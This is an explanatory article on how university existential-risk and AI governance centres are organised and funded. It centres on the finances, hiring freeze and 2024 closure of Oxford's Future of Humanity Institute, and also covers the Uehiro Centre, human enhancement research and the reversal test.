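# How existential-risk and AI governance research groups are organised and funded inside universities

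## How a university research centre is set up and paid for

Existential-risk and AI governance research groups are university centres that study threats to humanity's survival and how societies can steer artificial intelligence. There are few of them, and most have relied on time-limited funding from a small group of donors. The best known is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, initially for three years, and which closed on 16 April 2024. It developed alongside Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which dates from 2003. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside FHI in 2017 and left the university in 2021. Oxford also housed the Global Priorities Institute from 2018 to 2025. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2012) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2016). The United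 States has the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and Germany has an AI ethics institute in Munich that started with money from Facebook.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover, so a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Human enhancement, an early interest at Oxford, is the use of drugs, genetics or devices to raise human abilities above the normal range. AI governance is the study of the laws, institutions and norms that steer AI development and use. Many of the donors and researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do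 the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

### Who signs and who decides

A research centre is rarely a legal person, so the university must employ its staff and sign its contracts. At Cambridge, the legal person is a corporation called "The Chancellor, Masters, and Scholars of the University of Cambridge", which is also the charity, according to the university's *Governance* page. Cambridge researchers may not sign for their own funding, because the university's *Guidance for Aspiring and Current Principal Investigators* (2018) reserves that power to a central research office. At Oxford, research contracts may be signed by four officers, including the Vice-Chancellor and the Executive Director of Research Services, or by anyone they delegate this power to.

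A centre's host unit is the faculty, department or school that houses it and approves its posts and spending. The centre's director answers to that unit. FHI's host was the Faculty of Philosophy. CSER began in a humanities research centre that, under the statutes of the University of Cambridge, belongs to no faculty or department and has its own management committee. A director therefore depends on the funder for money and on the host for permission to spend it, and the funder and the host may have different aims.

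Research groups have two common ways to bypass their host university. They can use an intermediary charity, which is a non-profit outside the university that receives donations and spends them on the group's behalf. Or they can become a spin-out, which means leaving the university and forming a separate legal body.

### The funders

Five sources of money recur:

- Open Philanthropy, since November 2025 Coefficient Giving: mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.
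- The Future of Life Institute, an American charity: private donations, among them $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and a much larger gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin in 2021.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund: chiefly Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype and, like Moskovitz, an investor in AI companies.
- The Leverhulme Trust: an endowment, with a large holding of Unilever shares, that goes back to the will of the soap manufacturer William Lever.
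- Public research councils, such as those within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the European Research Council: taxes.

Open Philanthropy is the largest funder in most of these cases. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its staff chose the grants and Good Ventures supplied the money. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes this arrangement as "outsourced staff". Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because other donors had joined. It directed over $100 million from donors besides Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to November (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

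### What each kind of money permits

The University of Oxford's *Donations* guidance distinguishes gifts from grants by who keeps control of the money. The university owns a gift outright once it has accepted it, and the donor "may not retain any explicit or implicit control". A grant pays for specific research within the sponsor's constraints, and the university reports on it. According to CSU Pueblo's *Guidance on Distinguishing Gift vs Grants in External Funding*, sponsors of American grants usually reserve the right to check the spending line by line and reclaim any money not spent on the specified research.

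A gift gives a centre better terms with its funder, but the advantage is less clear with its host university. Oxford treats a gift as restricted if the donor states in writing a purpose narrower than the university's general ones, or names a sub-unit of a department. But under its Donor Charter (University of Oxford, 2024), a donor's wishes create no new trust or other legally binding obligation. If the university's academic priorities change, it says it will discuss other uses with the donor.

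A funder's label does not reliably show whether an award is a grant or a gift in the university's sense. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes a "grant" of £1,620,452, but FHI meant to put most of it into its reserves, which makes it closer to what a university finance office means by a gift.

Conditional funding is money that a funder promises but releases only when a condition is met, such as a successful hire. This protects the donor from paying for an unfilled post, but the university has to run the search before it receives the money. An endowment is capital that the university invests, spending only the return. It can support a post indefinitely but requires a lot of capital. At an assumed payout of 4 per cent a year, a post that costs £70,000 a year needs £1.75 million. The core budget, which in Britain comes largely from student fees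 and a government block grant, can also fund permanent posts, though a new centre competes for it with every existing subject. Under the plans in the UK government's *More targeted R&D investment towards driving UK growth and jobs*, the block grant will only keep up with expected inflation over the current spending period.

### From a funder's decision to a first salary

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for a technical AI governance programme at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The money was to support postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) lists the University of Oxford as the recipient. A university handles such an award roughly as follows, according to Oxford's rules and, where they are more explicit, Cambridge's.

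1. The funder decides, often on a budget that the university has already approved. Cambridge submits an application only if the department supports it, and both the department and the research office must sign off the costs. A department that is worried about teaching cover or administrative time can end the matter here.

2. The university checks the funder. Cambridge does this for every new funder before anyone may cost the project. Oxford refuses money that would influence its decisions, interfere with teaching and research or harm its reputation, among the grounds in the University of Oxford's *Donations and research funding* policy. Difficult cases go to a committee. Under the regulations for the University of Oxford's *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding* (2009), senior officers must know who the donor is even when the money comes through an intermediary.

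3. The university accepts the money. For a grant, central staff negotiate terms and sign; they handle about 7,000 contracts a year, by the figure in the University of Oxford's *Research Contracts Administrator* job advertisement. A gift goes through the Gift Registry into a development trust's bank account. If the department wants to count it as research income, Research Services must first endorse that, under the University of Oxford's *Accounting Guidance Notes*. Disputed terms or a queue can hold things up.

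4. The finance division opens a project account. The department has to supply the donor's written statement of purpose, and for a gift the budget is the sum received, whatever the donor has pledged. This step can be slow even when nobody objects: FHI staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant into its account, after funder and university had both approved it.

5. The host unit approves the post. It can decline with the money already in the bank, and from 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring.

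6. A panel chooses the researcher. Oxford keeps donors informed but reserves the right to nominate candidates and manage the search. Outside faculty members sat on FHI's early panels, and Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that this pushed some appointments towards people whose work other academics would recognise. A panel may also appoint nobody.

7. The researcher signs a contract with the university, starts work, and the university charges the salary to the project account.

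The student newspaper Cherwell (2025) called the university's checks on donors opaque and pointed out that some very large donations remain anonymous to the public. The university replied that its committee reviews all significant new funders and new gifts. The check is lighter for regular funders. Under the university guidelines reproduced in Christ Church's *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* (2020), a donor whose earlier gift passed will normally pass again unless circumstances have changed. The guidelines also allow the university to reconsider money it has already accepted if it learns something it could not reasonably have known at the time.

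Many grants run for a fixed term, so a delay after the award can leave less time for the work. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) sets out a rule, in force since April 2026, that limits extensions to a project's end date to six months in total, except for reasons to do with people's circumstances. A centre that takes a year to fill a three-year post may have only two years of work left to offer.

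### Why the posts are temporary

All this is soft money, meaning that the post depends on time-limited outside funding rather than the university's core budget. The university is the employer and would have to pay the salary itself if a contract outlasted the award, so it usually sets the contract to end when the funding does. It may still owe money at that point. At the University of Cambridge, a researcher who has spent two years or more on such a contract qualifies for redundancy pay when it expires, and only certain funders will cover that.

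Professors and lecturers hold most of the permanent posts. They teach a faculty's students, and the faculty pays them from its core budget or an endowment. A centre's director may be one of these permanent academics while everyone the director hires is on a fixed-term contract. Administrators can also be permanent. The University of Oxford offered a permanent job, at £31,459 to £36,616 a year, to a contracts administrator who would help process awards like these.

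Reserves make grant-funded jobs somewhat more secure. In early 2017 FHI was spending about £1 million a year, largely from academic grants that arrived irregularly, and had £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, enough for about four months. It planned to use £1 million of its new award to raise its reserves to £1.327 million, enough for about sixteen months. Open Philanthropy expected that FHI could then make job offers that did not depend on pending grant applications, and keep staff on between grants. This makes moving to Oxford for a job less risky, although the reserves only postpone the end of the job.

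### Overheads

Overheads, or indirect costs, are the share of an award that the university takes for buildings, administration and other shared costs. Funders commonly quote them as a percentage of direct costs (the money for the research itself) rather than of the total award. An award of *T* with an overhead rate of *r* therefore leaves *T* / (1 + *r*) for research. From an award of £1,000,000, overheads of 10 per cent leave about £909,000 and overheads of 40 per cent leave about £714,000. If a three-year post costs £210,000, the lower rate leaves enough for four posts and the higher rate enough for three.

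Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps a university's overheads at 10 per cent of direct costs. A request for $110 can include $10 of overheads, but a request for $100 cannot, because $10 is about 11 per cent of the remaining $90. The university may not charge overheads on money it passes to other organisations. On an award the size of Oxford's £4.25 million, the cap would allow about £387,000 in overheads.

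UKRI, the largest public funder of research in Britain, typically pays 80 per cent of a project's full economic cost, including overheads, and the host institution has to find the rest. A funder that pays all direct costs but caps overheads at 10 per cent of them can contribute a similar amount. For a project with direct costs of £714,000 and true overheads of 40 per cent, which costs about £1 million in all, UKRI would pay £800,000 and the funder with the cap about £786,000. The two would pay the same amount if true overheads were 37.5 per cent. Above that rate, the university has to find more money under the cap.

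Actual overhead rates are often close to that figure. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research funder, spent about $26 billion on direct costs and $9 billion on overheads, or about 35 per cent of direct costs (NIH, 2025). The Trump administration tried to cap the rate at 15 per cent. Universities sued, and the litigation ended in their favour in April 2026, according to the American Council on Education's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026).

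Universities have also begun to resist low indirect-cost rates from private funders. Oxford now takes 2.5 per cent of each gift, up to £250,000, towards its fundraising and alumni work. Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and its engineering school have asked foundations for at least 15 per cent since November 2025. Harvard's *Indirect Costs* rules allow them to accept an award with a lower ceiling only if they can recover the shortfall another way, such as by charging part of a professor's salary to the award. That rule would apply to a grant at Coefficient Giving's 10 per cent rate.

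## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

In 2005 James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, gave Oxford over £70 million, at the time the largest donation in the university's history. A small part of it paid for a few salaries at FHI for three years. Nick Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, had learned from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin meant to fund research on the future, and he put his case to the university's development office. Staff liked to tell a story in which Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner. The journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, could not identify the dinner, since Martin died in 2013 and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which.

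Two people, Anders Sandberg and Ough, have told the institute's history at length. Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed, wrote its final report, which Oxford's repository lists as deposited on 12 April 2024, four days before the closure. He calls the report an epitaph and an oral history, and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough interviewed former staff, first for a magazine and then for a book. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions by repeating an earlier statement. Almost everything on record about the quarrel between the institute and the faculty therefore comes from people who worked for the institute, though they disagree about who was to blame.

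### From three researchers to forty

Martin's donation created what is now the Oxford Martin School, which funds research groups across the university's faculties. The School funded FHI and asked it to look for long-term problems that cut across the more specific topics of the School's other institutes, but the Faculty of Philosophy hosted it. In its first years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and shared an office building with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Much of the FHI researchers' work was on human enhancement.

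According to Sandberg, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. He adds that some of this work was done to satisfy grants. One member complained at the time that, without unrestricted money, the group had to chase academic funding and then do less relevant research to earn it. The member worried that this might in turn put off the private donors whose money could have solved the problem.

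FHI turned to AI by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of machines that far exceed human intelligence. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, while he was still writing it. The book became a bestseller, Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and funding followed. FHI added an AI governance programme in 2017, then doctoral scholarships and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore, in 2018. It also added a team on biological risks. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff.

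FHI's output also included *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord's book on existential risk for general readers. Its members popularised several terms, including "information hazard", which means true information that can do harm when it spreads. Owain Evans and two research scholars built a test of whether AI models answer truthfully, and Ough reports that large developers still used it in 2025. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's output was of low quality and perhaps harmful. She objects to sorting risks into separate categories, such as AI or pandemics, when the same institutions and incentives may be producing several of them. People at FHI usually replied that a small institute could do little about such underlying causes.

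### Who paid

The table lists the funding in chronological order. The amounts up to and including the European Research Council's grant come from Sandberg, and the later ones come from Open Philanthropy's grants list and its pages on individual grants.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School | £1.2m | Programme on future technology |
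| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 | Donations |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | Several researchers' AI projects |
| By 2017 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $115,652 | Biosecurity |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | General support, mostly reserves |
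| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.4m | AI, biosecurity, research scholars |
| 2018–2020 | Open Philanthropy | $939,263 | Doctoral places |
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | £1.3m | Research scholars |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $3.1m | Early-career programmes |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $30,000 | Survey of economists |
| After August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | Administration |

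Sandberg estimates that until 2016 the Martin School supplied about 60 per cent of the institute's funding, and Amlin and private donors about 20 per cent each. The amounts he gives for these three sources total roughly £4.2 million over eleven years. He must be leaving out competitive research grants, because the three shares already add up to about 100 per cent without the Future of Life Institute's money or the European Union's grant for the early enhancement project.

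Amlin, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), paid FHI to study the risk created by insurers all relying on the same few catastrophe models. An error in one model might hit the whole industry at once, and Amlin wanted to know how serious this was. The work led to a scoring system for systemic risk in 2015. Sandberg believes it was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford philosophy, but says it was not a natural fit for the institute, which later handed the research on. FHI had to do the work because Amlin was paying, although Sandberg apparently enjoyed it.

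Musk's share is harder to trace. Ough describes a single donation, which he calls the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, but gives no sum. Musk gave money to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in that charity's first round of grants the same year, so his money probably reached Oxford this way. If so, another organisation chose who received it. When FHI closed, a Guardian headline still described it as run by an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", although Open Philanthropy had by then given it many times as much as Musk had.

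Open Philanthropy had doubts from the start about how much additional funding would achieve at FHI. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant, thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis of AI risk then available. But Open Philanthropy also noted in its write-up that a substantial fraction of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom, whose time was already paid for, and that he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance. More money might therefore buy proportionally less. Open Philanthropy called Bostrom's use of his time a deliberate choice and not necessarily unreasonable.

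In July 2018, Open Philanthropy offered the institute up to £13,428,434 over three years, according to its grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. This was eight times what it had offered a year earlier and the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. According to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), £6 million was paid up front and the rest depended on recruiting staff. By January 2021, when Open Philanthropy last revised the page, it had committed $12,250,810, or £9.4 million at about $1.30 to the pound. It had therefore released less than half of the money that depended on hiring, and about £4 million remained.

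Much of Open Philanthropy's award to FHI stayed unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and its later hiring freeze. The terms of the award made both problems worse, because FHI had to recruit someone before the next instalment was released, and every appointment had to go through the faculty. If the faculty could process only a few posts a year, the money would arrive slowly however many good candidates applied. Sandberg does not say how much was unspent, or how much of that Open Philanthropy never released and how much sat in Oxford's accounts.

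### How Bostrom ran it

Bostrom wanted to free unusual people from ordinary academic duties. He told Ough that he thought of his researchers as jewels and was building a setting for them. Staff did not have to teach. In the early years they still had to write papers that other academics would recognise, but that pressure eased as funding came with fewer obligations. The institute held very few planning meetings, and most of its meetings were for discussing ideas.

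Bostrom arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, and he spent half of each year in Montreal with his family. Tanya Singh, who ran operations and was for a time his executive assistant, told Ough that she knocked on Bostrom's office door seven or eight times in five years. By every account Ough heard, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty.

Researchers worked on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg defends this by saying that Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts were the only way to risk hiring an unconventional candidate. About 30 per cent of the people hired were offered an extension when their first contract ended. He thinks the arrangement selected people who loved the work over careerists. In the online discussion of Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell replied that it also filters out mid-career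 academics, particularly those with families, who would never give up a permanent post for a temporary one, and that refusing that risk does not make someone a careerist. If he is right, the contracts may have added to the shortage of senior supervision that Open Philanthropy had noticed in 2017. The faculty's rules also limited senior hiring. Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy.

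The researchers' freedom depended on a few administrators who dealt with the university for them. Bostrom recalls that Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, started by volunteering for the lowest-level office tasks. Because of Oxford's pay scales, people like them earned far less than they could have elsewhere.

Flynn also reported the institute's best-known statistic, that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into its account. His colleagues jokingly defined one "Oxford" as the work of reading and writing 308 emails. Flynn insists that the number is no exaggeration. But it describes only one grant, and neither he nor Sandberg gives the exact amount, how long the process took or what the emails were about. It is therefore good evidence that the process could go badly wrong, but weak evidence of how it usually went.

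Flynn has mixed feelings about the admiration that the operations staff now receive. He wrote in the same discussion of Sandberg's report that their sacrifices later had terrible consequences for their health, families and sometimes careers, and he urged others not to copy them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an earlier FHI administrator who became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, agreed. He thought the institute praised people for working absurd hours when it should have fixed the dysfunction that made those hours necessary, and that it could have done so in the early years.

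### The freeze

Several former staff date the worsening of relations to 2018, when Timpson became chair and Open Philanthropy made its largest award. In 2019 the staff brainstormed what might end the institute, and many suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom later wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when he felt new rules and procedures were starting to slow FHI down.

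In 2020, Jan Kulveit, who had led a team that forecast the first wave of Covid-19, wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world before a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to software engineers outside Oxford. The expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that academic grants took too long to process for work on such a fast-moving crisis, though he does not allege malice.

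Freezes on hiring and fundraising began in late 2020. Sandberg says the faculty imposed both, while Ough says the university imposed the hiring freeze. Neither the faculty nor the university has published its reasons.

A hiring freeze was especially damaging to a group whose staff were on short contracts. If 40 people hold contracts averaging two and a half years, about 16 contracts end in the first year. If 30 per cent of those people stay on, about 11 leave. At that rate, with no replacements, the group falls to about 21 in two years without any dismissals. The real numbers will have differed, since some people left before their contracts ended and the freeze had exceptions, but FHI also shrank. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In 2021 its AI governance team, by then its largest, had left the university.

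In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3,121,861 for early-career researchers, which is difficult to reconcile with a freeze on fundraising. The grant went through the University of Oxford, so FHI was not using an outside charity to avoid the rule. The freeze most likely had exceptions. Ough reports that the hiring freeze was briefly lifted from time to time after negotiation, and the faculty may have treated fundraising the same way. FHI may also have begun the application before the freeze, because the grant continued support from May 2020, when Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records two grants totalling £1,298,023. Open Philanthropy's page does not mention the freeze.

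The award also does not prove that FHI hired anyone with the money. On its *Research Scholars Programme* page, FHI told applicants to expect a new round in 2021 but said the timing was uncertain, "partly" because of the pandemic. Ough says that the freeze covered new research scholars. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a much smaller grant in August 2021, of $30,000 for a survey of economists.

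Some of Open Philanthropy's support for FHI bypassed the university. Open Philanthropy reports that it gave $400,000 for FHI's administrative costs through the Effective Ventures Foundation, an intermediary charity, and a further £1.5 million to the same charity for offices that FHI shared with other longtermist organisations. An outside charity could pay for offices and administrative help but could not appoint researchers to Oxford posts.

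### Attempts at rescue

FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to make the case to the vice-chancellor, who heads the university, for giving the institute more autonomy from its faculty. Staff told Ough that the appeal was poorly received. He does not date it but places it after the freeze began and before the next setback, which came from inside the institute.

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed and led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. His letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Cotton-Barratt says he had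 hoped it would help FHI improve. Bostrom thought it was well meant but says it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

The senior staff discussed several ways out. Bostrom could keep control of the research and hand management to a chief executive. FHI could become a spin-out or join one of Oxford's colleges, which are legally separate from the university. It also held talks with the physics department about a transfer. None of these changes happened. People valued the Oxford name and were reluctant to leave. Ough also reports that some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to physics.

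When Singh left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. That year the institute also became unable to update its own website. Staff were still hopeful that summer, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to spend heavily on longtermist causes and they were travelling to and from the Bahamas to see his team. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fraud damaged the reputations of people associated with him.

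### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted on Twitter a document by Bostrom titled "Apology for an Old Email". In 1996, aged 23, Bostrom had written to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical human improvement. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. He says he apologised within 24 hours. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, had found the email, and Bostrom published it himself when he heard it was about to come out.

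Bostrom wrote in his apology that he completely repudiated the email and called it disgusting. He attributed some differences in cognitive ability to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, and said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. That last remark drew much of the criticism. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology.

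The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff who asked the university about their future got no answer, because the university would discuss FHI only with its director. In August 2023 a university representative told him that Oxford did not consider him "to be a racist" and considered his apology sincere. Ough quotes the representative, but the university has not published its findings. Bostrom returned to his duties.

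In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and asked for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

### Why it closed

The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before Bostrom's email became public, so neither event can have caused it, though both are popular explanations for FHI's decline. Most of the shrinkage had also happened by then. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, suggested that the collapse of FTX may have had something to do with the end of FHI.

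The email or FTX could still have influenced the decision of late 2023. Bostrom told Ough that he asked the university whether the email had played any part and that it said no. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it had just cleared him, so it might have given that answer whether or not it was true. There is no evidence either way on whether FTX played a part.

Many former staff blame the faculty. Flynn wrote that FHI died because Oxford killed it, and every former member Ough spoke to believed that the freezes and other measures were meant to stifle its work. An academic in another department had the impression that Oxford's philosophers had little regard for FHI. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, says that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". These accounts make hostility plausible, but all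 the testimony about motive comes from outside the faculty. The freezes may also have had an administrative cause. A faculty that cannot keep up with its hiring has a reason to stop hiring and to stop new grants, because each grant brings an account to open, reports to write and more posts to fill.

Ó hÉigeartaigh puts most of the blame on Bostrom. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that he expected "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship with the faculty to be the biggest single cause of the outcome. He had dealt with the faculty on FHI's behalf for four years and thought he had partly repaired relations for a time. He has said elsewhere that FHI repeatedly suffered badly for being uncooperative. The offences Ough lists are small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments, and FHI once failed to cancel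 a SIM card it had bought for a guest, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience of the institute comes from its earlier years, so his view of the freeze is partly inference, but two people who were there later agree with much of it. Cotton-Barratt made the same complaint in his 2021 letter. Sandberg, in a report that otherwise blames "suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and several times made serious missteps in communicating with the rest of Oxford. Both men admired the institute and had no obvious reason to invent faults in it, so their accounts are better evidence than the theories about the faculty's motives.

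The remaining explanation is FHI's size, and the two sides come closest to agreeing on it. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the body that housed it, though he does not say by what measure, and that it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg attributes the unspent money partly to the faculty's limited administrative capacity. Bostrom reports that Oxford's stated reason for the closure was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. A philosophy faculty makes a few long-lasting appointments and teaches the same subjects for decades, but this one had taken on a group that wanted to hire quickly in many disciplines on two- or three-year contracts. The group's award also paid out more the faster it hired.

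Growth and neglect together probably explain the freeze better than either does alone. A director on good terms with the faculty might have persuaded it to take on more administrators, perhaps at the donor's expense. A group of only four people could have annoyed the faculty for years without much consequence. The faculty was evidently willing to house related research, since the Global Priorities Institute, a smaller group that published in a more conventional academic style, stayed there until 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh also says there was animosity on both sides by the end, which may be why problems that looked administrative in 2020 were still unsolved three years later.

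Oxford publicly explained the closure in three sentences. It said that the university and its staff "regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that, after such consideration, "the decision was made to close" FHI. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field", which it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue. It did not say who made the decision, what was wrong with the structure, why the freeze lasted more than three years, or why FHI could not move to another department.

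Within four months Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with entirely new staff, to do big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. The lab may have come with money for its own administrators, which would fit the explanation Bostrom says he was given, but Oxford has not said how a faculty without the capacity to run one institute could take on a new lab.

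## Human enhancement research and Oxford's Uehiro Centre

Julian Savulescu, the philosopher who told Bostrom about James Martin's plans, came to Oxford in 2002 from Melbourne, where he had run the ethics unit of a children's research institute. He had degrees in medicine, neuroscience and bioethics. The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese charity, funded his new professorship, according to Times Higher Education. In 2003 Oxford created the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics within the Faculty of Philosophy, and Savulescu directed it until 2022.

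FHI developed "inside and alongside" the Uehiro Centre, in Sandberg's words. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who worked at the centre, helped set FHI up and brainstormed names for it.

### What the foundation pays for

Eiji Uehiro, a Japanese writer and educator whose father had survived the bombing of Hiroshima, started the foundation in 1987 to promote moral education. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's own page, the foundation established the Oxford chair in 2002 and has supported the centre since 2003. A University of Oxford podcast page dates the centre to 2002, probably by confusing it with the chair.

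The foundation also funded an annual series of three public lectures and pays some of the staff. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Annual Report 2021-22* (2022) lists "Uehiro-funded staff" separately from new projects with outside funding. Neither the centre's history nor the university's later announcements make clear whether the foundation endowed the named chair, as people often assume of such posts, or covers its costs as they arise.

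Other funders paid for particular projects. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, gave Savulescu a senior award to study responsibility in health care, according to St Cross College's *Professor Julian Savulescu*. He also co-directed a Wellcome-named centre for ethics and humanities with colleagues in public health, psychiatry and history. The Martin School housed his programme on ethics and the new biosciences, and later one on infectious disease. The Uehiro Centre therefore also depended on temporary funding, but the Uehiro foundation's support continued as individual projects began and ended.

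### The European project

The European Union funded ENHANCE, the main joint project on enhancement, which ran from 2006 to 2008. The EU's 2004 work programme on science and society had already asked for research on technologies that might raise human mental and physical capacities, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. A coordinator in Bristol ran the project, which covered cognition, mood, sport and longer life. FHI and the Uehiro Centre worked together on cognition.

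The EU wanted the grant to help policymakers and improve public understanding as well as produce philosophy. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford team produced the required "deliverables" while also using the money to create a protected space for the questions that most interested them. FHI later did something similar with much larger sums.

Savulescu and Bostrom edited *Human Enhancement* (2009), a collection that became a standard reference work. Savulescu and Sandberg also wrote about drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic attachment. Not all of this work favoured the technology. In 2014 Savulescu, Sandberg and Brian Earp published a paper on the danger that such drugs could be used as a high-tech "conversion" therapy against sexual minorities.

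By 2010 FHI was winding down its enhancement work. According to Sandberg, this was because AI and existential risk looked more urgent and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. Some FHI members continued this work, partly with colleagues at the Uehiro Centre, where enhancement remained one topic among many in practical ethics.

### The reversal test

The best-known argument from this period appears in *The Reversal Test* (2006), in which Bostrom and Ord asked why so many people think that making everyone cleverer would be bad overall, even if the method were safe. Critics had warned of boredom, deadlier weapons and greater inequality. Bostrom and Ord suspected that some of this opposition came from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

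They had psychological evidence that status quo bias is common. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's. In the second, 58.3 per cent chose to keep theirs and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service. It is unlikely that each group happened to have the service that suited it best.

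The test applies to anything that can vary by degrees:

1. Someone believes that raising a quantity, such as average intelligence, would make the world worse.
2. Ask that person whether lowering it would make the world better. Most people say no.
3. The person is now committed to the view that the present level is a local optimum. If *V*(*x*) is how good the consequences are at level *x*, and *x*₀ is the present level, then *V*(*x*₀) is higher than both *V*(*x*₀ + *d*) and *V*(*x*₀ − *d*) for a small change *d*.
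4. Few points on a typical curve are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.
5. The person therefore owes an explanation. If none is available, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

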